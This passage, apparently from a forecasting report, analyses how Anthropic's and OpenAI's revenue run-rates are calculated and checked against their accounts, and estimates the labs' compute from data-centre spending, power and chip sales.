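With calendar months, the run-rate would seem to grow 11% between February and March only because March is longer. Four-week periods avoid this.

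The length of the period matters more when sales are growing. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives the run-rate at the middle of the quarter, while multiplying the last month's revenue by twelve gives the run-rate one month later. Anthropic's run-rate grew ninefold in 2025, or about 20% a month, so the quarterly method would have given a figure about a sixth lower than the monthly one.

Some companies report annual recurring revenue (ARR), which strictly means only income that repeats, such as subscriptions. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Counting only subscriptions would therefore reduce its $65 billion summer run-rate to around $13 billion. Reports often use "ARR" for the whole run-rate, so you can't tell from the label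 alone what a figure includes.

OpenAI's current method is less clear than The Information's report suggests. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) says the company adds income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of usage, which sounds closer to Anthropic's formula. OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Forlini. A gap of a few per cent between the two labs' run-rates therefore means little.

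### How trackers turn reports into a series

*AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) explains that Epoch AI records two dates for each revenue figure, the date it describes and the date its source was published. OpenAI's $28 million of revenue for 2022, for example, has an as-of date of 31 December 2022, but the press report of it came out on 29 August 2023. Plotting that figure by publication date would put it eight months late.

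Each record also shows whether the number came from the company or from a journalist's sources, and how much Epoch AI trusts it. Epoch AI rates specific figures from official sources as "confident" and credible press reports based on inside sources as "likely".

The database converts every figure to an annual rate and labels which type it was. A full year's revenue and a year-end run-rate can both be dated 31 December, although the full-year figure covers sales over the previous twelve months. For OpenAI in 2025, these were about $13 billion and $21 billion. Anyone fitting a trend should use only one type, or date the yearly totals to around the middle of the year.

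Growth rates over short intervals are very sensitive to dates. Anthropic's run-rate crossed $19 billion at the end of February 2026, and The Information reported that the company announced $30 billion on a Monday in early April, apparently the 6th. Sustained for a year, that growth would multiply the run-rate 217-fold if the $30 billion figure is for 31 March and 91-fold if it is for 6 April, though neither multiple is useful as a forecast.

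Errors in timing matter less over longer intervals. Anthropic's revenue run-rate grew ninefold in twelve months, from $1 billion to $9 billion. If that growth took eleven months, the annual rate is 11-fold, and if it took thirteen, the rate is 7.6-fold. Epoch AI warns that its figures come mainly from media reports and may be wrong about timing, and that the error ranges on its fitted trends account only for statistical noise.

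Rounding can make growth look like decline. OpenAI's run-rate was reportedly $25 billion in February, but at the end of March the company said it was earning $2 billion a month, which implies a run-rate of $24 billion. Both figures could describe the same level of sales. If OpenAI used its four-week method, a $25 billion run-rate means it sold $1.92 billion in four weeks, which was the exact length of February, and that rounds to $2 billion a month.

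### Checking run-rates against the accounts

Outsiders could properly test Anthropic's run-rates for the first time when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of its share offering. US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in such a prospectus, though not the quarterly ones. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion.

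If a run-rate grows smoothly from *R₀* to *R₁* over a year, the year's revenue is:

revenue = (R₁ − R₀) ÷ ln(R₁ ÷ R₀)

For Anthropic in 2025, this is (9 − 1) ÷ ln 9, or about $3.6 billion. The company recognised $0.9 billion more than that.

Part of the gap arises because run-rates are based on past sales. A figure based on the last 28 days reflects the rate of sales about two weeks earlier, on average. When revenue grows ninefold a year, it grows about 9% in two weeks, so the true rate of sales was always about 9% above the latest run-rate. Correcting for this raises the estimate to $4.0 billion.

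The rest seems to come from the timing of growth within the year. The table compares the smooth curve with the prospectus revenue reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The last quarter's figure is the annual total minus revenue from the earlier quarters.

| 2025 ($bn) | Smooth growth | Corrected by two weeks | Recognised |
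|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| July–September | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| October–December | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Anthropic was ahead of the smooth curve for most of the year, and furthest ahead in the third quarter, so it must have grown faster than the curve in the first half and more slowly towards the end. Epoch AI's trend analysis also found weak evidence of a slowdown after July 2025. Rounding may also explain part of the gap, since a starting run-rate of $1.2 billion would raise the smooth estimate by about $0.2 billion.

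OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 put its revenue at $13.07 billion. The writer Ed Zitron published the accounts and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Subtracting Anthropic's share from You and Bye's combined totals for the two labs implies that OpenAI's run-rate rose from about $5.5 billion to $21 billion during the year. That fits Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), which projected in October that the run-rate would pass $20 billion by the end of the year.

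Assuming smooth growth between those run-rates gives estimated revenue of $11.6 billion. Including the two-week correction and the $13 billion run-rate reported for August raises the estimate to about $12.4 billion, 5% below the figure in the accounts. Rounding in the run-rates could explain a gap that small, as could revenue that OpenAI recognised but left out of its run-rate.

Anthropic's accounts for 2026 allow a closer check:

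| 2026 | Recognised revenue ($bn) | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue × 4 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.73 | about 140% | 18.9 |
| April–June | 11.56 | 144% | 46.2 |
| July–September | 16.96 | 47% | 67.8 |

In late May, Anthropic announced a run-rate of $47 billion. The preceding 28 days fell in the middle of the second quarter, so the figure agrees well with the $46.2 billion in the table.

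The $65 billion reported for the end of July fits less well. With steady growth of 47% a quarter, the run-rate would have been about $60 billion then and would have reached $65 billion around 21 August. Either growth was fast until July and then slowed sharply, or the reported date is about three weeks too early. A forecaster would draw different conclusions about the summer slowdown in each case.

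### Gross and net booking

Many customers buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through a cloud company such as Amazon. Anthropic uses gross booking for these sales, so it records the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. Under net booking, a lab records only the share it keeps.

By contrast, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models on its cloud, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the computing. A renegotiation in April 2026 ended that share, according to Epoch AI.

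Suppose a customer pays $100 to use an Anthropic model through a cloud company, and running the model costs $40. Anthropic reportedly gives its cloud partners about half of the margin, which here is about $30 of the $60.

| Per $100 sale | Anthropic, gross | Anthropic, if net | OpenAI via Microsoft, before April 2026 | OpenAI via Microsoft, since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $70 | $20 | $0 |
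| Cloud company's cut, as an expense | $30 | – | – | – |
| Computing cost | $40 | $40 | – | – |
| Left for the lab | $30 | $30 | $20 | $0 |

Before April, the same amount of customer spending could therefore add five times as much to Anthropic's revenue as to OpenAI's, even though Anthropic kept only one and a half times as much. Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models now add nothing to OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI's revenue series excludes demand from customers who buy the models through Microsoft.

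A lab reports revenue gross if it is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the product and is responsible for delivering it, and net if it is an agent arranging the sale for someone else. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic regards itself as the principal in each transaction. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about their role.

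In April 2026, OpenAI executive Denise Dresser told staff in a memo that Anthropic's run-rate was "inflated", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Gizmodo reported that OpenAI claimed Anthropic was overstating its $30 billion run-rate by about $8 billion. The corrected figure would be $22 billion, below OpenAI's run-rate of about $24 billion.

A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would reduce its revenue by a much smaller amount, 6–10%. Figures for 2025 support this, as Anthropic's cloud partners received $360 million that year, or 8% of its revenue.

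Net booking could reduce Anthropic's revenue by more now, because cloud resale has become a bigger part of the business. Epoch AI estimates that sales through clouds were roughly $1 billion in 2025, less than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. According to the 2026 prospectus, the share is nearly half. If the clouds keep 20–40% of those sales, as Epoch AI estimates, net booking would reduce Anthropic's total by 10–20%. For the reduction to reach OpenAI's figure of $8 billion, or 27% of the run-rate, the clouds would have to keep more than half of every dollar they sold. OpenAI may have treated Anthropic's sales like its own old deal with Microsoft, in which Microsoft kept 80% but also paid for the computing.

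These accounting differences could have changed which lab was ahead in April. A 10% cut would have left Anthropic at $27 billion, ahead of OpenAI, and a 20% cut would have left both at $24 billion. By the summer, Anthropic was ahead regardless of the accounting. Even OpenAI's 27% would reduce Anthropic's $65 billion to about $47 billion, and OpenAI reported just over $40 billion.

### The series through 2026

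The table lists the run-rates by the date they describe, as closely as the reports allow. Anthropic's figures use gross booking.

| 2026 | Anthropic ($bn) | OpenAI ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 9 | about 21 |
| February | 19 | 25 |
| End of March | 30 | 24 |
| Late May | 47 | |
| End of July | 65 | |
| August | | over 40 |
| End of September | | about 50 |
| End of October | 80 (Sacra's estimate) | |
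| End of November | | about 50 |

Adding Sacra's estimate to OpenAI's latest figure gives about $130 billion for the two labs together in the autumn, compared with $105 billion in August.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. The prospectus says price reductions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain little of the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models were less attractive than its rivals', mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in the third quarter, and expects growth to have picked up since. Sacra's $80 billion is consistent with faster growth since then, but it is an outside estimate. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so its quarterly filings will soon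 show whether the estimate was right.

OpenAI, by contrast, grew nearly 50% in the third quarter and then stalled. Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 4 December that OpenAI's run-rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, adds that OpenAI had expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. The two reports are consistent, since steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would reach about $63 billion at the end of November, and $50 billion is about 20% below that.

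The run-rate had already been flat for about six weeks when OpenAI released its latest model, GPT-6.2, on 17 November. The model's poor reception, which is part of the reports' explanation for the slowdown, therefore can't account for slower growth in October. That may have come from competition or the end of a surge in demand for GPT-6, which came out in September.

The outside tracker TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, estimated OpenAI's run-rate at $44.5 billion on 27 August, $55.2 billion on 2 October and $56.25 billion on 25 November. Its last figure is 12% above the one in the press, but both sources show almost no growth since the start of October. TickerTrends published these estimates after the slowdown had become news, so they are weaker evidence than a forecast would have been.

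OpenAI's accounts give some support to its earlier run-rates. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to Huxiu, which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion. Annualised, that is about $40 billion, close to the run-rate OpenAI reported in August, the middle month of the quarter.

OpenAI's total also doesn't show the differences between its businesses. Advertising had a run-rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion but only about 6% of the total. The company told Forlini that its enterprise run-rate had doubled in the third quarter.

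### Revenue that may not last

A run-rate equals the next year's revenue only if sales stay at their current level, and spending by customers who pay by usage can change very quickly. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, which is revenue that customers have committed to but Anthropic has not yet earned. This was less than its revenue for the second quarter alone. Anthropic has started offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which should make its future revenue more predictable.

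Run-rates also don't show churn, the rate at which customers leave. If a lab loses $1 billion of yearly business and wins $3 billion, its run-rate rises by $2 billion, the same as if it had lost nothing and won $2 billion. High churn becomes visible in the run-rate only when new sales slow.

A single large bill can also distort a run-rate. Willison (2026), repeating an anonymous claim in Axios, describes a company that accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month after failing to set usage limits for its employees. Multiplying that by 12 adds $6 billion to the run-rate, or 13% of the $47 billion that Anthropic announced in late May. The same $500 million would be only 4% of second-quarter revenue in the accounts. It isn't clear whether that month fell within the period Anthropic used to calculate its run-rate.

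Credits can have a similar effect. A customer might prepay $12 million for a year's usage. The accounts would recognise the money as the customer used the service, but a run-rate based on four weeks of invoices could turn the payment into $156 million of annual revenue. Free promotional credits create the opposite problem, because they generate usage that no one has paid for. The reported formulas refer to "sales" and "revenue", which suggests that the labs avoid the worst of these errors, but the formulas don't show how the labs treat credits.

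A lab may also choose to give up some of its revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That would be $1.7–2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion it earned in the first nine months of the year.

Losing one large customer would matter more. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million, according to a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, cited in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Some investors have guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that let users switch between models from different labs. In the first nine months of 2026, the top five customers together provided about 25% of revenue. Anthropic therefore probably depends less on any one customer than it did in 2025, although 25% of revenue is now $8.3 billion.

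### Customers who are also investors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it. Some also invest in the labs. The prospectus describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", and Amazon has announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Critics call such arrangements circular because the money a company invests can return to it as revenue.

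Most of this circulation inflates the cloud companies' revenue rather than the labs'. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it all on that company's computing, the cloud company reports $10 billion of sales. The lab records the investment as financing, so its run-rate doesn't change. Its run-rate rises only if the cloud company buys the lab's models. If it spends $1 billion on models for its own staff, $1 billion of the lab's revenue comes from the lab's own investor.

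When Amazon resells Claude to an outside business, the money comes from that business, even though it passes through Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. The large share of Anthropic's revenue that arrives through cloud companies is therefore not evidence of circular demand. Microsoft's GitHub is a mixed case, because it pays for models but developers and their employers pay it for Copilot.

A measure of independent demand would exclude what the partners buy for their own use and include what they resell, but the published totals don't separate the two. The top-five figure sets a rough limit, since a partner that bought enough for its own use would be among the five. Circular buying probably accounts for less than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, unless many smaller purchases also came from investors.

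### What the revenue costs

Run-rate leaves out costs, so a lab can raise it by selling at a loss. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to Landymore. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. The labs' spending on compute explains much of the difference. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, though a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

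Anthropic's operating result also depends on which costs are counted. It made an operating loss in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The loss included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, as well as the high price of short-term computing. Without those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic had a profit margin of 15%, down from 19%.

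Net losses are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue. Of this, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are debts that investors can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss. This part of the loss involved no cash, and Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the same period.

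## Do dollars, gigawatts, chips and revenue agree with one another?

The same data centre can appear as capital spending in its owner's accounts, as power at the site, as revenue for a chip vendor and as a compute bill for the lab that rents it. With a price per gigawatt or per chip-hour, a forecaster can convert one of these figures into another and check whether they match. For the end of 2025, two separate methods give results within 6% of each other for OpenAI but more than 40% apart for Anthropic.

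### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power covers $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and grid connection. A gigawatt of facility power costs less, typically $30 billion, because some of that power runs the cooling instead of servers. The two figures imply a peak PUE of 1.27, so dividing spending by $30 billion to estimate IT power gives a result that is 27% too high.

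Epoch AI modelled the cost of a hypothetical 1 GW data centre that a US hyperscaler owns, connects to the grid and fills with Nvidia GB200 racks. Server prices come from SemiAnalysis, and building costs from an index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend. Owning and running the site costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. The annual cost would be $13 billion if the servers lasted only three years. A site with its own gas plant would probably cost more to build.

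The debt raised for Anthropic's data centres gives a rough check on the model's $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists $15.2 billion of loans for five sites with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. That averages $10.6 billion per gigawatt, with individual projects ranging from $7.7 billion to $13.3 billion. Investors also committed $34.5 billion for "more than 1 GW" of Google's TPU systems. Buildings and equipment together come to $35 billion per gigawatt if those systems exactly fill the five sites, and $45 billion if they amount to barely 1 GW. The model's $38 billion falls within that range, though loans may not cover the full cost of a site.

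A second cost model, from the research firm Bernstein, seems to give a slightly lower estimate. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, memory makers receive 3–4% of a data centre's capex, or about $1–1.2 billion per gigawatt, which implies a total cost of roughly $30–33 billion per gigawatt. That matches Epoch AI's figure if Bernstein means facility power, and is 13–21% lower if it means IT power.

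### How many gigawatts would 2026's spending buy?

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. AI's share of their recent capex could be anywhere from about 61% to 90%, so this calculation assumes 75%:

- AI spending: $730 billion × 0.75 = $548 billion
- IT power: $548 billion ÷ $38 billion = 14.4 GW
- Facility power: $548 billion ÷ $30 billion = 18.3 GW

With an AI share of 61%, the IT power would be 11.7 GW, and with 90% it would be 17.3 GW.

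These figures show what the money could buy at standard prices, not how much power the four companies switched on during the year. Some of the 2026 money pays for land, shells and substations at sites that won't have live servers until 2027 or 2028. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) adds that some capex goes towards future leases and power contracts, and towards maintaining existing systems.

Counting only equipment avoids much of this timing problem, because servers usually start running within months. Alphabet spends 65% of its technical-infrastructure money on servers and networking. If that share held for all four companies' AI spending, they would buy $356 billion of equipment, enough for 13.7 GW at $26 billion per gigawatt. Using the 75% that Microsoft spends on short-lived assets instead gives 15.8 GW. Early payments for buildings therefore seem to distort the result less than uncertainty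 about AI's share of spending does.

Converting capex to gigawatts can underestimate capacity when some sites are leased. A company that puts its own servers in a building on an ordinary lease spends $26 billion of capex per gigawatt instead of $38 billion. If a quarter of the new capacity were in such buildings, the average would be $35 billion per gigawatt, and the same capex would equip 15.6 GW. A company that rents capacity from a neocloud, chips included, may need no capex for it.

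Rising memory prices have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory at 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, and Microsoft has also cited higher memory and storage prices. If higher prices added 15% to equipment costs, a gigawatt would cost $42 billion, and the $548 billion would buy 13.1 GW.

Data-centre buildings also outlast the servers inside them. When an owner replaces old servers in an existing building, the spending adds computing capacity but little or no power. This has little effect while most servers are new, but it will weaken the link between capex and gigawatts as replacements take up a larger share of spending.

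Vendors' chip sales provide a check on the four companies' 14.4 GW. If sales keep growing at the recent rate, vendors will sell about 33 million H100e in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 processor needs 2,090 watts of IT power and counts as 2.53 H100e, which works out to 826 watts per H100e. At that rate, the year's chips would need about 27 GW of IT power worldwide, and the four companies would account for 53% of it.

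The hyperscalers' true share is probably higher, since they provided 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter, and Google and Amazon also buy large numbers of their own chips. The low prices of those chips may explain why the dollar conversion falls short, because the cost model assumes that every server is an Nvidia server. At Epoch AI's median price, $1 billion buys Google about 194,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity in TPUv7 chips, but only about 68,000 in Nvidia B200s.

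### Why did Nvidia's share of capex fall?

Nvidia reports how much of its data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, so outsiders can compare that revenue with the hyperscalers' capital spending. Joseph Chen of DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, did this for the five largest cloud operators in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (2026). He found that they spent $181.5 billion in the June 2026 quarter, while Nvidia's hyperscale revenue was $48.7 billion. Nvidia's revenue was therefore 26.8 cents per dollar of capital spending, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier.

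The headline of Chen's article describes this as a fall over one year, but his other figures suggest a small rise. Capex grew 87% over the year, and *Nvidia's hyperscale revenue doubled again* (Chen, 2026) reported even faster growth for Nvidia. The table works backwards from these figures and Nvidia's later results.

| Capex quarter | Nvidia's hyperscale revenue ($bn) | Five operators' capex ($bn) | Cents per dollar |
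|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 24 | 97 | about 25 |
| September 2025 | 35 | 106 | 33.2 |
| June 2026 | 48.7 | 181.5 | 26.8 |

Between the first two quarters, Nvidia's revenue from these customers rose about 44% while their capex rose only 9%. They are unlikely to have changed what they buy that much in three months. Nvidia's quarters end about four weeks after theirs, and Nvidia can record a sale to a server maker before a hyperscaler pays for the finished machine. Much of the peak may therefore be due to timing, which makes it a poor starting point for a trend.

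Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of this, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion, from neoclouds, industry and other businesses, was up 195%. These figures imply that hyperscale revenue grew 71%, from about $35 billion a year earlier. The four largest hyperscalers' capex grew 84% over the same period, so Nvidia's revenue from all hyperscalers fell from 30.7 to 28.6 cents per dollar of those four companies' capex.

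Amazon's spending outside its cloud business explains at least half of that fall. Without warehouses, satellites and other non-cloud assets, the figure falls from 33.0 cents to between 31.9 and 32.9 cents, depending on which AWS capex number is right.

Custom chips probably explain some of the rest. Broadcom's TPU shipments have grown quickly in 2026, and every TPU that Google installs in place of an Nvidia chip lowers Nvidia's share. Higher memory prices and more construction would lower it too. But a fast build-out can also shift Nvidia's sales from hyperscalers to neoclouds. *Nvidia's segment split tells only half the AI demand story* (Chen, 2026) puts Nvidia's July-quarter sales to customers other than hyperscalers at $40.3 billion. This group includes Nvidia's sales to neoclouds, even when a hyperscaler such as Microsoft rents the chips.

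A lower share of capex is therefore weak evidence of lower demand for Nvidia's chips. It is better evidence that forecasters shouldn't estimate chip purchases as a fixed percentage of capex. In the June 2026 quarter, using the peak of 33.2 cents per dollar of capex would have overestimated Nvidia's hyperscale revenue by $11.6 billion, or 24%.

### Two routes to OpenAI's compute

OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and press reports put its cloud bill for the year at $16.3 billion. Each figure can be used to estimate how many chips OpenAI was using.

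The power-based estimate divides the 1.9 GW among the types of chip that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. This gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents, or a little over 900 per megawatt. Epoch AI allows for rounding, errors in OpenAI's figure and a 10% chance that the figure is for facility power.

The spending route first needs a rate of spending at the end of the year, since the bill covers all twelve months. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion in 2024, so its spending grew 2.4-fold. If it grew smoothly:

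- Rate at the end of 2025: $16.3 billion × 2.4 × ln 2.4 ÷ (2.4 − 1) ≈ $24.5 billion a year
- Cost of one H100e for a year at $1.70 an hour: $1.70 × 8,760 ≈ $14,900
- Chips: $24.5 billion ÷ $14,900 ≈ 1.64 million H100e

The $1.70 is the price that reproduces Epoch AI's median under smooth growth. Its own model uses a range of prices and growth patterns.

| OpenAI's compute (H100e) | From power | From spending | Spending result compared with power |
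|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | +32% |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | −6% |

The brackets show 90% intervals. They overlap in both years, so the 2024 results don't contradict each other. But the upper end of the 2025 spending interval is more than twice the lower end, so the close match that year is partly luck.

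OpenAI's older contracts could account for the gap in 2024. On the same smooth curve, it was spending at a rate of $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024, and 506,000 H100e implies a price of about $2.30 an hour. At $3.03 an hour, the same money would rent 384,000, which matches the result from power. One-year H100 rentals cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to just over $2 during 2024, so OpenAI may still have been paying the earlier price for many of its chips. Rounding also matters more for 2024, since 0.6 GW could be off by 8%, while the later figure of 1.9 GW could be off by less than 3%.

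Compute estimates based on power and those based on spending differ more in growth than in the latest level. The power figures put the growth in OpenAI's compute in 2025 at 4.5-fold, and the spending figures put it at 3.2-fold. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for specific dates.

The reported cloud bill is also uncertain. OpenAI's leaked accounts show costs of $34 billion for 2025, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that close to half of this, about $16.3 billion, went to Microsoft. That figure may include payments for things other than cloud services, and it excludes what OpenAI paid Oracle and CoreWeave. Ed Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, reports that OpenAI spent $3.65 billion on inference at Microsoft in the third quarter. Epoch AI's figures leave only about $8 billion for inference in the whole year, so the third quarter would account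 for 44% of the total, compared with 27% if spending had grown smoothly. If Zitron's number is right, the annual bill was probably higher than $16.3 billion, and the chip estimate based on spending would rise.

OpenAI's rent also looks reasonable next to the cost of owning a data centre. An annual rate of $24.5 billion for 1.9 GW is $12.9 billion per gigawatt. The owner's annual cost per gigawatt is $8.5 billion in Epoch AI's model with GB200 servers, and $10.8 billion in an earlier version with H100s. On these estimates, the cloud companies would keep 16% to 34% of the rent, before allowing for idle capacity.

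### Why don't Anthropic's power and spending match?

OpenAI estimated in an investor memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% of what OpenAI spent.

OpenAI had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (taekim) describes the memo as an argument for OpenAI's lead, so deliberately overstating Anthropic's capacity would have weakened that argument. OpenAI could still have made an honest mistake. When reporters asked about the memo, Anthropic referred them to its finance chief's remarks about a deal for about 3.5 GW from 2027 (Quartz, 2026).

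The spending figures give little support to Epoch AI's suggestion that Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in 2025, so that the bill for the year included only a few months of the newest chips. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion in 2024, and smooth growth from there implies an annual rate of $10.8 billion at the end of 2025, only 44% of OpenAI's rate on the same date. The same growth would put the bill for the first quarter of 2026 at about $3 billion, which is what Epoch AI says Anthropic reportedly spent. If spending had surged at the end of 2025, that bill should have been larger.

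Differences in efficiency explain a little more. Amazon's Trainium2, which probably used about half of Anthropic's power, provides 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 977 for the rest of Anthropic's chips. Anthropic therefore had 74% of OpenAI's power but only 68% of its compute. If both labs had paid the same price per unit of compute, Anthropic's spending rate would have been 68% of OpenAI's.

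Cheaper chips can explain much of the remaining gap. Dividing each lab's spending rate by its estimated compute gives $1.60 per H100e-hour for OpenAI and $1.03 for Anthropic, or 36% less. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs its owner 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar speed. Anthropic rented a mixture of Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips, so a 36% discount across all its compute is possible but large.

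The chips at Amazon's sites suggest that Anthropic paid some discount to OpenAI's price. Two Trainium campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000–700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). At OpenAI's price, Anthropic's total spending would have bought about 770,000 H100e. That would leave at most 270,000 H100e for all the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented, plus any Trainium chips at other sites.

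The two labs' power figures may also use different definitions. If the 1.4 GW was facility power with a peak PUE of 1.2, Anthropic's IT power was 1.17 GW, or 61% of OpenAI's. Explaining the bill would then take a discount of about 23%. The most likely explanation seems to be a discount on custom chips, combined with a 1.4 GW figure that somewhat overstates Anthropic's IT power. Epoch AI's range for that IT power, 1.0–1.9 GW, includes 1.17 GW.

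### How much compute did each lab have?

Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025:

| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
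| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and data-centre analysis |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were running, assuming chips take one quarter to deploy. OpenAI was probably ahead of DeepMind, but their intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be wrong.

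The DeepMind estimate starts with Google's 5.0 million H100e, of which about 69% were running. Alphabet's finance chief said that roughly half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, though the overall share could plausibly be from a third to two thirds. Applying 46% to the running chips gives 1.58 million H100e.

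Alphabet's accounts provide a weak check in dollars. The company spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mainly shared AI research, and was probably spending at a higher rate by December. Epoch AI calculates that if half of this research money paid for compute at Google's low internal cost, DeepMind had more than 1 million H100e for research alone, though it thinks that figure may be too high. Even so, the result suggests that DeepMind's total wasn't far below the estimate.

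For Meta, the main uncertainty is how many chips it uses to choose posts and advertisements for its apps rather than for frontier models. Epoch AI puts the lab's share at 33–80% and calls the estimate "pretty rough". Better data on Meta's chip purchases would barely narrow this range.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were at two Memphis sites that SpaceX has described in filings. But Epoch AI's methodology gives a slightly different median, 635,000, and a wider interval, 587,000–787,000. It assumes a one-in-three chance that part of the second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running.

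### What the newer bills show

Compute spending has risen quickly since these estimates. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, and its spending is growing 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

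Anthropic's prospectus confirms some of the earlier press reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026. Reports in the spring had put the first quarter at about $3 billion and the plan for the second at about $6 billion, for a total of about $9 billion.

The third-quarter bill is harder to convert into chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Google's recent deal with SpaceX shows how high prices can go. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips. These are probably Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour.

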